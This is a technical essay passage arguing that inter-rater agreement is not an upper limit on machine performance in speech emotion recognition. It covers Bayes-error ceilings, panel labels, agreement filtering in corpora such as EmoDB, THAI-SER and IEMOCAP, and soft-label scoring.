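Many papers treat inter-rater agreement as the upper limit on a model's score. On this view, if two people give a clip the same label only 58% of the time, nobody should expect a model to match people more often than that. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six explicit statements of the claim, one of which calls average agreement "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". Boguslav and Cohen searched for the claim's origin and asked a professional literature search service to do the same, but neither search found an authoritative source. None of the papers that made the claim cited one.

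The claim is false, as a short calculation shows.

### Why a model can match raters better than they match each other

Take one clip, and let p_k be the probability that a randomly chosen rater gives it the label k. Two raters who answer independently both choose k with probability p_k × p_k, so they agree with probability

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

Now take a model that always names the most common answer to this clip. It matches a single rater with probability

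M = the largest of p₁, …, p_K

and no other answer would match more often. None of the p_k is larger than M, so replacing one factor p_k in each square by M can only raise the sum:

A ≤ M × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) = M

A and M are equal only if all raters choose the same emotion or split evenly among several. On all other clips, the model matches a rater more often than a second rater does.

Suppose 70% of raters hear a clip as sad and 30% hear it as neutral. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, but a model that answers "sad" matches a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. The gap can be as wide with more emotions. If raters split 50, 30, 10 and 10% among four emotions, two of them agree 36% of the time, and a model that gives the most common answer matches a rater 50% of the time.

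The model's advantage is that it never gives the minority answer, whereas either rater may have done so when two raters are compared. It uses no information in the clip that people miss.

### Labels chosen by a panel

Most corpora of perceived emotion use a panel's label to score models, and that label is easier to predict than one person's answer. A panel of three chooses "sad" for the same clip if at least two members do, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. For a panel of five, the probability is 83.7%.

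People gain much less from the change. A sixth listener matches the panel of five if both say "sad" or both say "neutral", with probability 0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163 = 63.5%. (The listener has to come from outside the panel, because anyone who helped choose the label is more likely to match it.)

| Label used for scoring | Best possible model | Another rater |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's answer | 70.0% | 58.0% |
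| Panel of three | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| Panel of five | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| Panel of nine | 90.1% | 66.0% |

As the panel grows, the model's score approaches 100% and the rater's approaches 70%. So a model can look 20 or even 30 points better than people just by predicting what the typical rater hears.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows the same effect in practice. It compares labels that large language models gave to texts with those of three human coders. The models generally agreed more with the coders' majority label than with individual coders, and comparing the same model labels with the majority label instead raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average. Taking a majority vote among the models and comparing it with single coders raised alpha by 0.07.

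*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a more general account, for models that estimate how a group of people would judge something. The error of a human panel's average has two parts. One comes from the raters' shared bias and shared variation, and remains however many raters there are. The other is inversely proportional to the number of raters. With ten raters or fewer, the second part can be so large that a consistent but biased model has a smaller error than the panel.

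The ceiling for panel labels also depends on how the disagreement is spread over the clips, so it can't be calculated from kappa alone. Suppose two corpora each contain two equally common emotions. In the first, every clip splits the raters 70 to 30. In the second, 16% of the clips are unanimous and the other 84% split the raters 50 to 50. Raters agree 58% of the time in both, and kappa is 0.16 in both. If the majority vote of five raters sets each label, the best possible model scores 83.7% on the first corpus but 58% on the second, because nothing in an evenly split clip indicates which label the panel will choose. A larger panel would raise the ceiling for the first corpus but not for the second.

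### Evidence from simulations and published systems

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested the claim with artificial data, so that the researchers controlled everything that affects a label. Each item was a number x drawn from a normal distribution, and each of two simulated annotators labelled it 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and 0 otherwise. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a model that fits a curve of exactly this shape, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

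The model averaged an F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators' test labels, while the annotators averaged 0.58 against each other. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive items it finds.) Kappa was 0.35 between model and annotator and 0.16 between the annotators. The F1 scores are close to the 70% and 58% in the example above, and the results have the same cause.

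The simulated annotators were identical and very inconsistent, and the model had all the information they had. A second experiment varied these conditions:

- The annotators had different thresholds for answering 1.
- Their answers were more or less consistent.
- They also used a second variable that the researchers withheld from the model.
- In half the settings the model drew its answer at random according to its estimated probabilities, as a person might, instead of always giving the likelier one.

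Richie and colleagues ran 400 simulations for each of 54 combinations of settings, and the model did better than the annotators in 46. In seven of the eight combinations where it did worse, the model answered at random. In the eighth it answered consistently, but so did the annotators, who had identical thresholds and relied heavily on the variable the model lacked. Giving the annotators different thresholds widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model also did better in the combination the researchers consider realistic, where kappa was 0.61, the annotators' thresholds differed slightly and the model lacked a little information.

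The simulation shows that a model can in principle exceed rater agreement, but not how often real models do. The simulated model had the right form from the start and lacked at most one variable, whereas a speech model has to find the relevant properties of the voice by itself.

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. Their tasks included recognising medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in recordings of trials and finding stress errors in the German of French speakers. The systems' median score was 0.836, against a median agreement of 0.75. Boguslav and Cohen were looking for such counterexamples, so the number they found doesn't show how common they are. The systems that scored below the agreement had a median score of 0.59, though median agreement on their tasks was 0.76. Since the annotators were about equally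 reliable in both groups, the difference must lie mostly in the systems or the tasks.

Some of these comparisons are between a model's F1 and the annotators' kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this for tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement is practically zero and the two measures coincide. In speech emotion, chance agreement is often 15% or more. An accuracy of 65% and a kappa of 0.41 don't show that a model exceeds human agreement, because raters with that kappa may agree on half the clips before the correction for chance.

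### What low agreement does predict

Agreement still helps predict a model's score. In the first experiment of Richie and colleagues, the model scored higher in runs where the annotators agreed more (r = 0.48). Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, including those that scored above agreement, the correlation between agreement and score was 0.51. Passonneau, Lippincott and colleagues (2008), in *Relation between Agreement Measures on Human Labeling and Machine Learning Performance*, had seven people label art history texts by category. Models trained on these labels often did well despite low agreement, but they did better on categories with higher agreement.

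This is partly because M² is one of the terms that add up to A, so M can't exceed the square root of A. For labels from single raters, the ceiling therefore lies between A and √A, both for one clip and for the average over a corpus. A is the raw agreement, before the correction for chance, so if raters agree on 58% of clips, no model can match a single rater more than 76% of the time. If they agree on 25%, the limit is 50%.

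Panel labels have no such limit, because a large enough panel nearly always picks the emotion that listeners hear most often, even if only 40% of them hear it, and a model can learn to predict that choice. Most corpora have three to ten raters per clip, so the panel's choice still depends partly on chance.

A ceiling also matters only to a model that comes near it. Burmania, Abdelwahab and Busso (2016), in *Tradeoff between Quality and Quantity of Emotional Annotations to Characterize Expressive Behaviors*, studied 648 acted videos with about 28 raters each and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. They estimated the reliability of a whole panel with the Spearman–Brown formula,

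R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the agreement between raters and n their number. With r = 0.42, five raters give a reliability of 0.78 and twenty give 0.94. The formula is meant for averages of scores, so for votes on categories it is only a rough guide. Going from five raters to twenty changed the majority label of 36 out of 514 videos. But the accuracy of a speech classifier trained and tested on these labels rose only from 47.1% to 47.9%. Its errors came mainly from the classifier, which would have needed a much better grasp of the voice before the quality of the labels began to hold it back.

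### Estimating the ceiling from the ratings

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any model could reach, given the input and the way the labels arise. The ceiling is 1 minus the Bayes error. When each label comes from one rater, the Bayes error for a single clip is 1 − M, the share of raters who don't give the most common answer. The Bayes error for a corpus is the average of this share over its clips.

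*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a practical method for tasks with two classes. If c is the probability that an item belongs to the first class, the item's Bayes error is the smaller of c and 1 − c. Averaging this number over the items gives an estimate of the Bayes error for the task. The method needs only the probabilities, not a model or the items themselves. In practice, the probabilities come from the shares of raters who chose each class.

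The vote counts for Emozionalmente, with its five ratings per clip, are enough for a first estimate with more than two emotions. If every tie was between emotions with two votes each, the leading emotion had two votes on 1,131 clips, and its average share of the votes over the whole corpus is

(1,792 × 1.0 + 1,909 × 0.8 + 2,070 × 0.6 + 1,131 × 0.4) / 6,902 = 72.6%

The same counts imply that two raters agree on 54% to 57% of clips. This is a range because, when three raters chose the same emotion, the counts don't show whether the other two agreed with each other. So a model could match a single rater more often than raters match each other, although 72.6% is too high an estimate of how often.

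Estimates of this kind are only valid for the kind of label they come from. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, a study of emotion in written text, separates three ways of scoring a model:

- Against one randomly chosen rater, the best possible error is 1 − M.
- Against a majority label, the error depends on the number of raters as well, as in the table for panels above.
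- Against the whole distribution of answers, the model has to give a probability for each emotion. It then pays a penalty, the cross-entropy, that can't fall below the uncertainty (entropy) of the raters' own answers.

For the clip that 70% hear as sad, that minimum is 0.88 bits. A model that gives "sad" a probability of 0.7 reaches it. An overconfident model that gives it 0.9 scores 1.10 bits, although both models would name the same emotion.

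The formulas above are for accuracy. Unweighted average recall (UAR) counts every emotion equally, so the best answer for a clip is the emotion with the largest p_k relative to its share of all labels. If 60% of raters hear a clip as neutral and 40% as sad, but 80% of the labels in the corpus are "neutral" and 20% are "sad", the best answer is "sad", because 0.4 / 0.2 is larger than 0.6 / 0.8. A ceiling for accuracy therefore shouldn't be compared with a UAR score unless the emotions are about equally common.

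### What the estimate depends on

The raters have to receive the same input as the model. If they saw the actor's face, as IEMOCAP's raters did, their votes give the ceiling for a model with sound and picture. Inoshita defines the probabilities for a particular population of raters, set of instructions, context and list of labels, so changing any of these changes the ceiling. For example, a ceiling calculated from Toronto students' votes doesn't apply to labels from online workers, and merging the calm and neutral labels raises the ceiling.

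Estimates also treat disagreement as a property of the clip, though some of it comes from careless raters. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) lists causes of disagreement including different backgrounds, emotional bias, missing context and a lack of interest in labelling accurately, and warns against treating all of it as noise. A model can't predict careless raters' mistakes, so those mistakes belong in the calculation of the ceiling when the model is tested against their labels, but they have to be removed to measure how ambiguous the speech itself is.

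Inoshita assumes that each rater reports what they perceive most of the time and otherwise gives an arbitrary label, and estimates how often labels are arbitrary from the answers of raters who judged many of the same items. Few papers correct for arbitrary labels, but doing so made a big difference for irony, one of the tasks studied for comparison, lowering the estimated minimum error from at least 20.6% to 13.9%.

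The ceiling also applies only to a model that gives the same answer whoever the rater is. Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) illustrate this limitation in *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*. Each of 60 Western and 60 East Asian participants sorted 2,400 short facial animations into six emotions or "other". The researchers used these ratings to test seven published theories about which facial movements express which emotion. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

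The theories scored 0.68 on average. The researchers also used animations that had received different labels to work out a *noise ceiling*, the highest score possible for any model given only the facial movements. It averaged 0.88. A better theory of the face could close the gap between 0.68 and 0.88. The gap between 0.88 and 1 exists because people label the same face differently, and closing it requires information about the person looking. The calculation uses only the trials in which an animation was repeated, under 3% of the total. A speech corpus with several ratings for every clip can give a better estimate.

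Snoek and colleagues found that theories fitted Western participants better for disgust, fear and surprise, and that adapting the theories to each culture improved their predictions. Similarly, a speech model given the identity of the rater who produced each label could score above the ceiling for a model without that information.

### How few ratings distort the estimate

The Emozionalmente figure of 72.6% is too high because it uses the vote share of whichever emotion leads among five raters, even when that emotion isn't the most common answer in the population. With one rating per clip, the leading emotion always has 100% of the votes, so the ceiling seems to be 100% however much people disagree. The table gives the average share of the leading emotion for three clips with two possible emotions.

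| Ratings per clip | 90% hear "sad" | 70% hear "sad" | 50% hear "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 74.6% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 71.2% | 62.3% |
| 50 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 55.6% |
| True ceiling | 90% | 70% | 50% |

The estimate is nearly right for clear clips even with three ratings per clip, but for evenly split clips it is still more than five points too high with fifty ratings. With about ten ratings per clip, as in RAVDESS and CREMA-D, the error is small for clips that lean clearly one way and around 12 points for those that don't.

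Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that this holds in general for two classes, where the mean of the smaller vote share does not, on average, overestimate the Bayes error. With m ratings per item, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/m where one class clearly leads, but only to 1/√m near an even split. For 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into animals or other things by about 50 people, they show that the shortfall is at most 0.3 percentage points, whereas the earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues allowed 56. Hardly any emotion corpus has 50 ratings per clip or classes this distinct, so the 0.3-point bound doesn't carry over.

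Inoshita shows how much the correction can matter for emotion. The study uses GoEmotions, a collection of texts with an average of 3.4 ratings each, and merges its labels into seven classes. Simply averaging vote shares gives a minimum error of 25.8%, while NSB, a statistical method designed for small samples, gives 39.1%. A well-known public classifier gets 38.8% of the test texts wrong, so it could still improve by 13 percentage points by the first estimate but has reached the limit by the second.

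Empirical Bayes falls in between. It uses the whole corpus to estimate what three raters' votes can't show about one text, such as how often texts with a vote for one emotion also attract votes for another. Inoshita doesn't settle on a single estimate. The estimated share of the classifier's error that is unavoidable ranges from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita rules out reading it as superhuman performance. It is a sign that the estimated minimum error is too high, or that the labels used for the estimate and for the test don't match. The only conclusion that holds under all the methods is that at least about a third of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable.

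That result is modest, but it seems appropriate for data with three ratings per item. Such data cannot support a single ceiling stated to a decimal place.

Splitting the raters into two groups gives a useful check. One group chooses the most common label for each clip, and the other group's answers serve as the correct labels. The resulting estimate tends to be too low because the first group sometimes picks the wrong emotion, whereas using all the raters for both purposes makes it too high. For the clip that 70% hear as sad, with five raters divided into three and two, the split gives 61.4% and the simple average gives 74.6%, compared with the true value of 70%.

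In Emozionalmente, splitting the five raters gives 59% to 62%, averaged over all possible splits. The ceiling for matching a single rater is therefore between about 59% and 73%. Two raters agree on at most 57% of clips, which is below even the low end of this range. Collecting more ratings per clip would narrow the range, but adding clips would not.

### When the label is the actor's instruction

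The calculation so far applies to labels that come from raters. RAVDESS, EmoDB and TESS normally use the intended emotion as the label, so the ceiling has to be calculated from different probabilities than p_k. Let q_k be the probability, given the recording, that the actor was told to express emotion k. The best possible score on a clip is the largest q_k, and the ceiling is the average of these values over the corpus. This ceiling measures how far the audio determines the instruction and doesn't depend on raters.

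Rater agreement therefore doesn't bound this ceiling in either direction. Suppose a corpus is half sad and half neutral clips.

| | Raters agree | Raters name the intended emotion | Ceiling for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors end every sad sentence slightly lower, but listeners don't notice and guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Actors' sad and neutral clips sound identical, and listeners call all of them neutral | 100% | 50% | 50% |

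The human recognition rate doesn't limit how high a model can score either. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) scores human accuracy against the panel label, but that still shows only how well one panel did the task. On CREMA-D, Keesing and colleagues' support vector machine scored about 25 points higher on unfamiliar speakers than raters who had only the voice. Listeners must therefore have missed or misread a good deal of the information in the voices about which emotion the actors were told to express.

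Sometimes the words alone are also enough to identify the emotion the actor was told to portray, as in SAVEE, where many sentences occur with only one emotion. The ceiling on scores is then high for a reason that has little to do with emotion.

*Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) reports how well eight acoustic measures, including pitch, loudness and duration, predict the intended emotion, which the actors were told to express, and the perceived emotion, which listeners heard. The study used 144 recordings by German-speaking actors from a Munich corpus and 160 by French-speaking actors from a Geneva corpus, all of meaningless sentences. The table gives the multiple correlations from a separate regression for each kind of emotion, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction.

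| Emotion | Munich, intended | Munich, perceived | Geneva, intended | Geneva, perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Fear | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Happiness | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

In all eight comparisons the acoustic measures predicted perception better than intention, though sometimes only slightly. Some of the difference probably comes from averaging the answers of 14 or more listeners, which removes much of their individual variation, whereas the actor's instruction is only yes or no. The correlations also aren't upper limits, because the correlation with intended anger in the Geneva corpus rose from 0.50 to 0.80 when the researchers replaced the eight measures with listeners' ratings of qualities such as roughness and trembling. The recordings evidently held information that the eight measures missed.

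The raters' votes that corpora publish are an unreliable basis for estimating the ceiling for intended emotions. Ushio and colleagues show the problem with the same set of small photographs. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the full-size pictures, which people then checked. The 50 people who rated each photograph saw only a 32 by 32 pixel version and were less certain. The Bayes error calculated from their votes was higher than the actual error of a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, which got 0.05% wrong. This was possible because the votes described a harder task than the one the labels came from. An actor's instruction is similar to the search term because it existed before anybody listened to the clip.

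Their remedy needs one label of the right kind for each item, which acted corpora have. For a question with two answers, such as whether a clip is meant to be angry or not, the steps are:

1. Sort the clips by the share of raters who answered "angry".
2. Replace these shares with new probabilities that never decrease along the sorted list and fit the actual instructions as closely as possible. This is *isotonic calibration*.
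3. Average the smaller of each new probability and its complement, which gives the Bayes error.

The result approaches the true Bayes error as the number of clips grows, provided that the raters' votes put the clips in the right order. Good calibration alone isn't enough. If half the clips are angry and a method assigns every clip a probability of 0.5, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they give an estimated Bayes error of 50% even if angry clips are easy to tell apart from the others.

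For emotional speech, the condition about order is the one most likely to fail. In the imaginary corpus where listeners guess, their votes don't order the clips at all, and the method would put the ceiling near 50% instead of 100%. CREMA-D's sad clips may be a milder case, since the voice-only panel label for them is right no more often than chance. Ushio and colleagues also leave extending the method to more than two classes for later work.

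When the labels are the emotions the actors intended, the highest possible score is at least the best score a model has reached on speakers and sentences that weren't in its training data, allowing for sampling error. This lower bound is more dependable evidence than listeners' votes, which can't set an upper bound because nobody knows how much of what the actors did the listeners failed to hear.

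## Correcting for clips removed because raters disagreed

Agreement filtering means removing clips on which too few raters agreed, or too few named the intended emotion. It raises human accuracy, rater agreement and model accuracy, although no listener or model has improved. In a made-up corpus, actors record 100 clips, half sad and half neutral. On 60 clear clips, 90% of listeners name the intended emotion and a model gets 95% right. On the other 40, 50% of listeners name it and the model gets 60% right.

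| | All 100 clips | The 60 clear clips |
|---|---|---|
| Human recognition rate | 74% | 90% |
| Rater agreement | 69% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Model accuracy | 81% | 95% |

No answer to any clip changes in the second column, yet kappa rises from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, and the model's lead over people shrinks from seven points to five.

Removing clips that raters disagreed on can raise both human and model scores. Keeping only the 1,792 unanimous clips in Emozionalmente would have raised alpha from 0.476 to 1 and the human recognition rate from 66.4% to 100%. Giordano and colleagues trained a model on the panel labels and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. It matched the panel label on 92.3% of the unanimous clips, 48.4% of the ties and 44.0% of the clips where the leading emotion had only two votes out of five.

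The recorded human rate is too high even for the clips that remain, because some of them passed by luck. If 75% of all listeners would recognise a clip, a panel of 20 has a 41% chance of reaching an 80% cutoff. Panels that reach it average 84% recognition, but a new panel would average 75% on the same clip. Human accuracy on a filtered set should therefore come from raters whose answers were not used in the filtering.

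### EmoDB with the missing clips restored

For two decades, researchers used EmoDB without the 281 clips that failed its 80% recognition rule, so the human recognition rate on the dataset could not fall below 80%, however good or bad the actors were.

Without the missing clips, a user could only work out limits for the score on the whole corpus. If a share w of the clips survives the filter and a model has accuracy s on them, its accuracy on all the clips lies between

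ws and ws + (1 − w)

The old version of EmoDB has 535 of the 816 clips now available, or 65.6%. A model with 95% accuracy on those clips could be anywhere from 62% to 97% accurate on the full set. The lower limit assumes that the model gets every removed clip wrong, and the upper limit assumes that it gets them all right.

The 2025 release replaces these limits with measurements. Burkhardt and colleagues took a speech model already trained to judge emotion in podcasts and fed its internal representation of each clip to a support vector machine. The training clips came from six speakers and the test clips from the other four. The release's data card, *emodb* (Burkhardt, Paeschke and colleagues), lists 304 clear clips for training and 231 for testing. The restored clips add 180 to the training set and 101 to the test set.

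| Training clips | UAR on clear test clips | UAR on all test clips | UAR on restored test clips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only (304) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| All (484) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The last column follows from the confusion matrices in the same paper. Adding the restored clips to the test set lowers the score by five or six points, and adding them to the training data raises it by six or seven. The same model scores 0.95 on the old test set and 0.90 on the new one, so someone comparing only the scores might think they came from two models and that the second was worse.

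The loss differs greatly from one emotion to the next. This table counts correct answers on the restored test clips.

| Emotion | Clips | Correct after training on clear clips | Correct after training on all clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Boredom | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| Disgust | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| Fear | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Happiness | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Neutral | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Sadness | 20 | 18 | 20 |

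Too few students recognised the 20 sad clips for them to pass the filter. Surprisingly, the model gets 18 of them right even when it has trained only on clear speech. Fear is hard for both the students and the model, and each version of the model labelled five of the 13 fearful clips happy. A filter based on human ratings therefore doesn't remove the clips that are hardest for a model, and the ratings can't show how much the filter has raised a model's score.

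These results come from one split of ten speakers. With 231 clear test clips, a score of 0.89 has a margin of error of about four points, and the real margin is wider because clips from the same speaker resemble each other. The restored clips include only three of anger. The model got all three right, but one mistake would have lowered its UAR on the restored clips by almost five points. The benefit of training on ambiguous clips is also uncertain, because that version had 59% more training data. Burkhardt and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

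The individual ratings have been lost, which also limits the correction. The data card gives each clip's average naturalness and its "confidence", the share of raters who chose its emotion label. A researcher can use these to estimate the human recognition rate on any subset, including the four test speakers, but cannot work out kappa or a panel label. For example, one fearful clip has a confidence of 0.45. The other 55% of raters may all have heard happiness or may have split among several emotions, and nobody can now find out which.

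### THAI-SER and a threshold chosen to reach an alpha

THAI-SER has 27,854 clips by 200 actors, who were assigned one of five emotions: neutral, angry, happy, sad or frustrated. Its makers filtered both the raters and the clips. Excluding a careless rater makes the measurement of a clip more accurate, but excluding a clip changes what the corpus contains.

To exclude careless raters, the makers set an entrance test, which 984 of 1,759 applicants passed. They then mixed in clips with an obvious emotion and clips that the rater had already heard, and discarded the work of anyone who didn't score above 50% on both. Changing the entrance test made little difference. Two pilots with other versions gave alphas of 0.379 and 0.397, against 0.413 for the full corpus, and panel accuracies of 54.9% and 60.0%, against 59.2%.

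Filtering the clips mattered much more. The makers gave each clip an agreement score, roughly the share of raters who chose the leading emotion, and set it to zero if no emotion led. They then raised the minimum score until alpha for the remaining clips reached 0.667, the lowest value that Krippendorff considered usable. The minimum was then 0.71, and *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* advises all users to drop clips that score below it.

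| Recordings | Alpha, all clips | Alpha, clips kept | Panel accuracy, all clips | Panel accuracy, clips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (27,854, of which 14,182 kept) | 0.413 | 0.692 | 59.2% | 77.2% |
| Improvised | 0.426 | 0.697 | 58.9% | 75.3% |
| Scripted, low intensity | 0.315 | 0.622 | 50.1% | 69.0% |
| Scripted, high intensity | 0.454 | 0.712 | 69.1% | 88.3% |

A corpus's makers can always pass Krippendorff's test by removing enough of the clips that raters disagreed on, because alpha reaches 1 once only unanimous clips remain. The value of 0.692 is therefore not evidence that listeners hear emotion in Thai speech more consistently than in Italian or English. The figure to compare with Emozionalmente's 0.476 is 0.413, though 0.413 also depends on the list of emotions and on how the calculation treats raters who chose more than one.

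Whether a clip passes the threshold also depends partly on how many people rated it. Most clips have three raters. Two votes out of three give a score of 0.67, which fails, while three out of four give 0.75, which passes. A clip that 70% of listeners hear as sad and 30% as neutral would pass 37% of the time with three raters and 74% of the time with four.

We can also roughly estimate from the table that the panel was right on about 41% of the 13,672 removed clips, twice the 20% expected from guessing among five emotions. These clips are harder than the others but still useful. The accuracy figures also imply that removing them raises the share of high-intensity clips from half of the scripted recordings to about 56% of those that remain.

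Unlike EmoDB's rule, this one ignores the intended emotion. A clip would stay even if every rater agreed on the wrong emotion, which is why panel accuracy on the kept clips is 77.2% rather than close to 100%.

The makers trained their baseline model on filtered studio recordings and report an accuracy of 59.8% for five emotions. That is 17 points below the panel accuracy of 77.2% on the kept clips. The model would seem as good as people if it were compared with the unfiltered panel accuracy of 59.2%. The 17-point gap is still a rough estimate, because the 77.2% is the accuracy of a panel, not of one listener, and includes recordings made over Zoom that the baseline test left out.

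Users of THAI-SER can at least undo the filter, because the published dataset, *thai ser*, lists each clip's assigned emotion, majority emotion, individual ratings and agreement score. They can score a model on the full set or try another threshold.

### IEMOCAP's utterances without a majority

Nobody removed the difficult utterances from IEMOCAP, but most studies drop them by requiring a single panel label. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors*, counted how the votes of its three raters fell:

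| Votes | Utterances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 2,383 | 24% |
| Two agree | 5,149 | 51% |
| No single leading emotion | 2,507 | 25% |

The usual four-emotion test is smaller still, with 5,531 utterances, or 55% of the corpus. Of the 4,508 missing utterances, 2,507 have no leading emotion. The other 2,001 have a valid panel label that isn't among the four, and 1,849 of those are labeled "frustration", which is more common than any of the four labels in the test. A report should count these two groups separately, because the speech in the first group is unclear, whereas researchers chose not to test the second.

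Dropping the split votes also sets a floor under human accuracy. If each rater gives one label, at least two of the three must match the panel label on every remaining utterance, so the average match can't be below 67%, even if all three were guessing. With the counts above it is

(2,383 × 1 + 5,149 × 2/3) / 7,532 = 77%

In the paper that introduced the corpus, Busso (2008) reports that raters matched the majority label 79% of the time on average in the improvised scenes, counting only utterances with a majority. Six actors who judged their own scenes matched the same labels 60% of the time. The comparison favours the raters, as Busso acknowledges, because the actors had no part in choosing the labels. Much of the 79% comes from the voting rule rather than the raters' skill.

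### Scoring every clip

The two common voting rules discard different amounts of data. The *majority rule* keeps a clip only if more than half of the votes go to one emotion, while the *plurality rule* keeps it if one emotion gets more votes than any other. *Minority Views Matter* (Chou, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of clips that each rule removes from four corpora, including MSP-IMPROV, which consists of acted dialogues, and MSP-Podcast, which consists of clips from podcasts.

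| Corpus | Clips | Removed by majority rule | Removed by plurality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, voice only | 7,442 | 35.8% | 8.6% |
| IEMOCAP | 10,039 | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| MSP-IMPROV | 8,438 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| MSP-Podcast | 90,978 | 47.8% | 18.6% |

Two studies that use "the panel label" for CREMA-D may therefore test on different numbers of clips, one on about 4,780 and the other on about 6,810. Both rules also discard the minority votes on the clips they keep. According to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, the plurality rule keeps 91% of CREMA-D's clips but only 59% of its ratings.

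Chou and colleagues propose an *all-inclusive rule* that removes no clips. Each clip gets a *soft label*, the share of votes for each emotion. If five raters answer neutral, angry, angry, sad and sad, the soft label is 0.2 for neutral, 0.4 for angry, 0.4 for sad and 0 for happy. To score a model, they count every emotion whose share exceeds 1/C as correct, where C is the number of emotions, and apply the same threshold to the model's probabilities. With four emotions the threshold is 0.25, so the correct answer here is "angry and sad". A model that gives 0.35 to each of those two and 0.15 to each of the others is completely right, while one that gives 0.45 each to neutral and happy is completely wrong.

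They tested this on the four corpora with a model based on wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from unlabelled speech. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each emotion. These are the results for CREMA-D when the model learned from soft labels.

| Test clips | Trained on clips with a majority | Trained on all clips |
|---|---|---|
| With a majority | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| With a plurality | 0.575 | 0.615 |
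| With a plurality but no majority | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| All clips, all-inclusive scoring | 0.671 | 0.710 |

In the first three rows, scores fall as rater agreement falls, which is the usual effect of filtering. The last row includes the most ambiguous clips and has the highest scores, but it uses all-inclusive scoring, in which more than one emotion can be correct for a clip and a model gets credit for each. The difference between an all-inclusive score and an ordinary one therefore doesn't measure the effect of filtering.

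One problem with the threshold is that the number of votes it requires depends on the number of emotions and raters. In MSP-Podcast, which has eight emotions, the threshold is 12.5%. If a clip has five ratings, an emotion chosen by one rater counts as correct, just as an emotion chosen by the other four does. In CREMA-D, which has six emotions and about ten ratings per clip, an emotion needs two votes.

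Comparing probabilities directly avoids both difficulties. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

D = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K log(p_K/q_K)

where p_k is the share of raters who chose emotion k and q_k the probability that the model gives it. It is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value that the raters' disagreement allows, so it is zero when the two match. For the clip that 70% hear as sad, the overconfident model that gives sadness 0.9 has a divergence of 1.10 − 0.88 = 0.22 bits. By this measure, the CREMA-D model trained on clips with a majority does slightly worse on all clips (0.059) than on those with a majority (0.055), and worst on those without even a plurality (0.066). *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches* warns that such values have no fixed upper limit and are hard to compare between corpora, and recommends reporting F1 as well.

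Soft labels matter for training too. Training on all clips gave the best score on the complete test set in 14 of 18 experiments, which combined three training methods with six sets of emotion labels (one for each of the four corpora and a second for two of them). Soft labels did better than single labels in 17 of the 18 comparisons. In Emozionalmente, Giordano and colleagues found no real difference in how often models trained on the two kinds of labels matched the panel's choice, but soft labels brought the model's probabilities closer to the votes, especially on ambiguous clips.

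Wu and colleagues suggest a different use for IEMOCAP's split votes. They score a model on how well it detects utterances without a leading emotion. A system could pass these on for further processing and name an emotion only for the others. This seems closer to what a practical system needs than a forced choice on every clip, but flagging an utterance as unclear doesn't identify the emotions the raters heard.

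All these methods need individual ratings, or at least the number of votes for each emotion. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that accept speech, could use soft labels for only five of its corpora, including CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, because they aren't published for the others.

### Arguments for filtering

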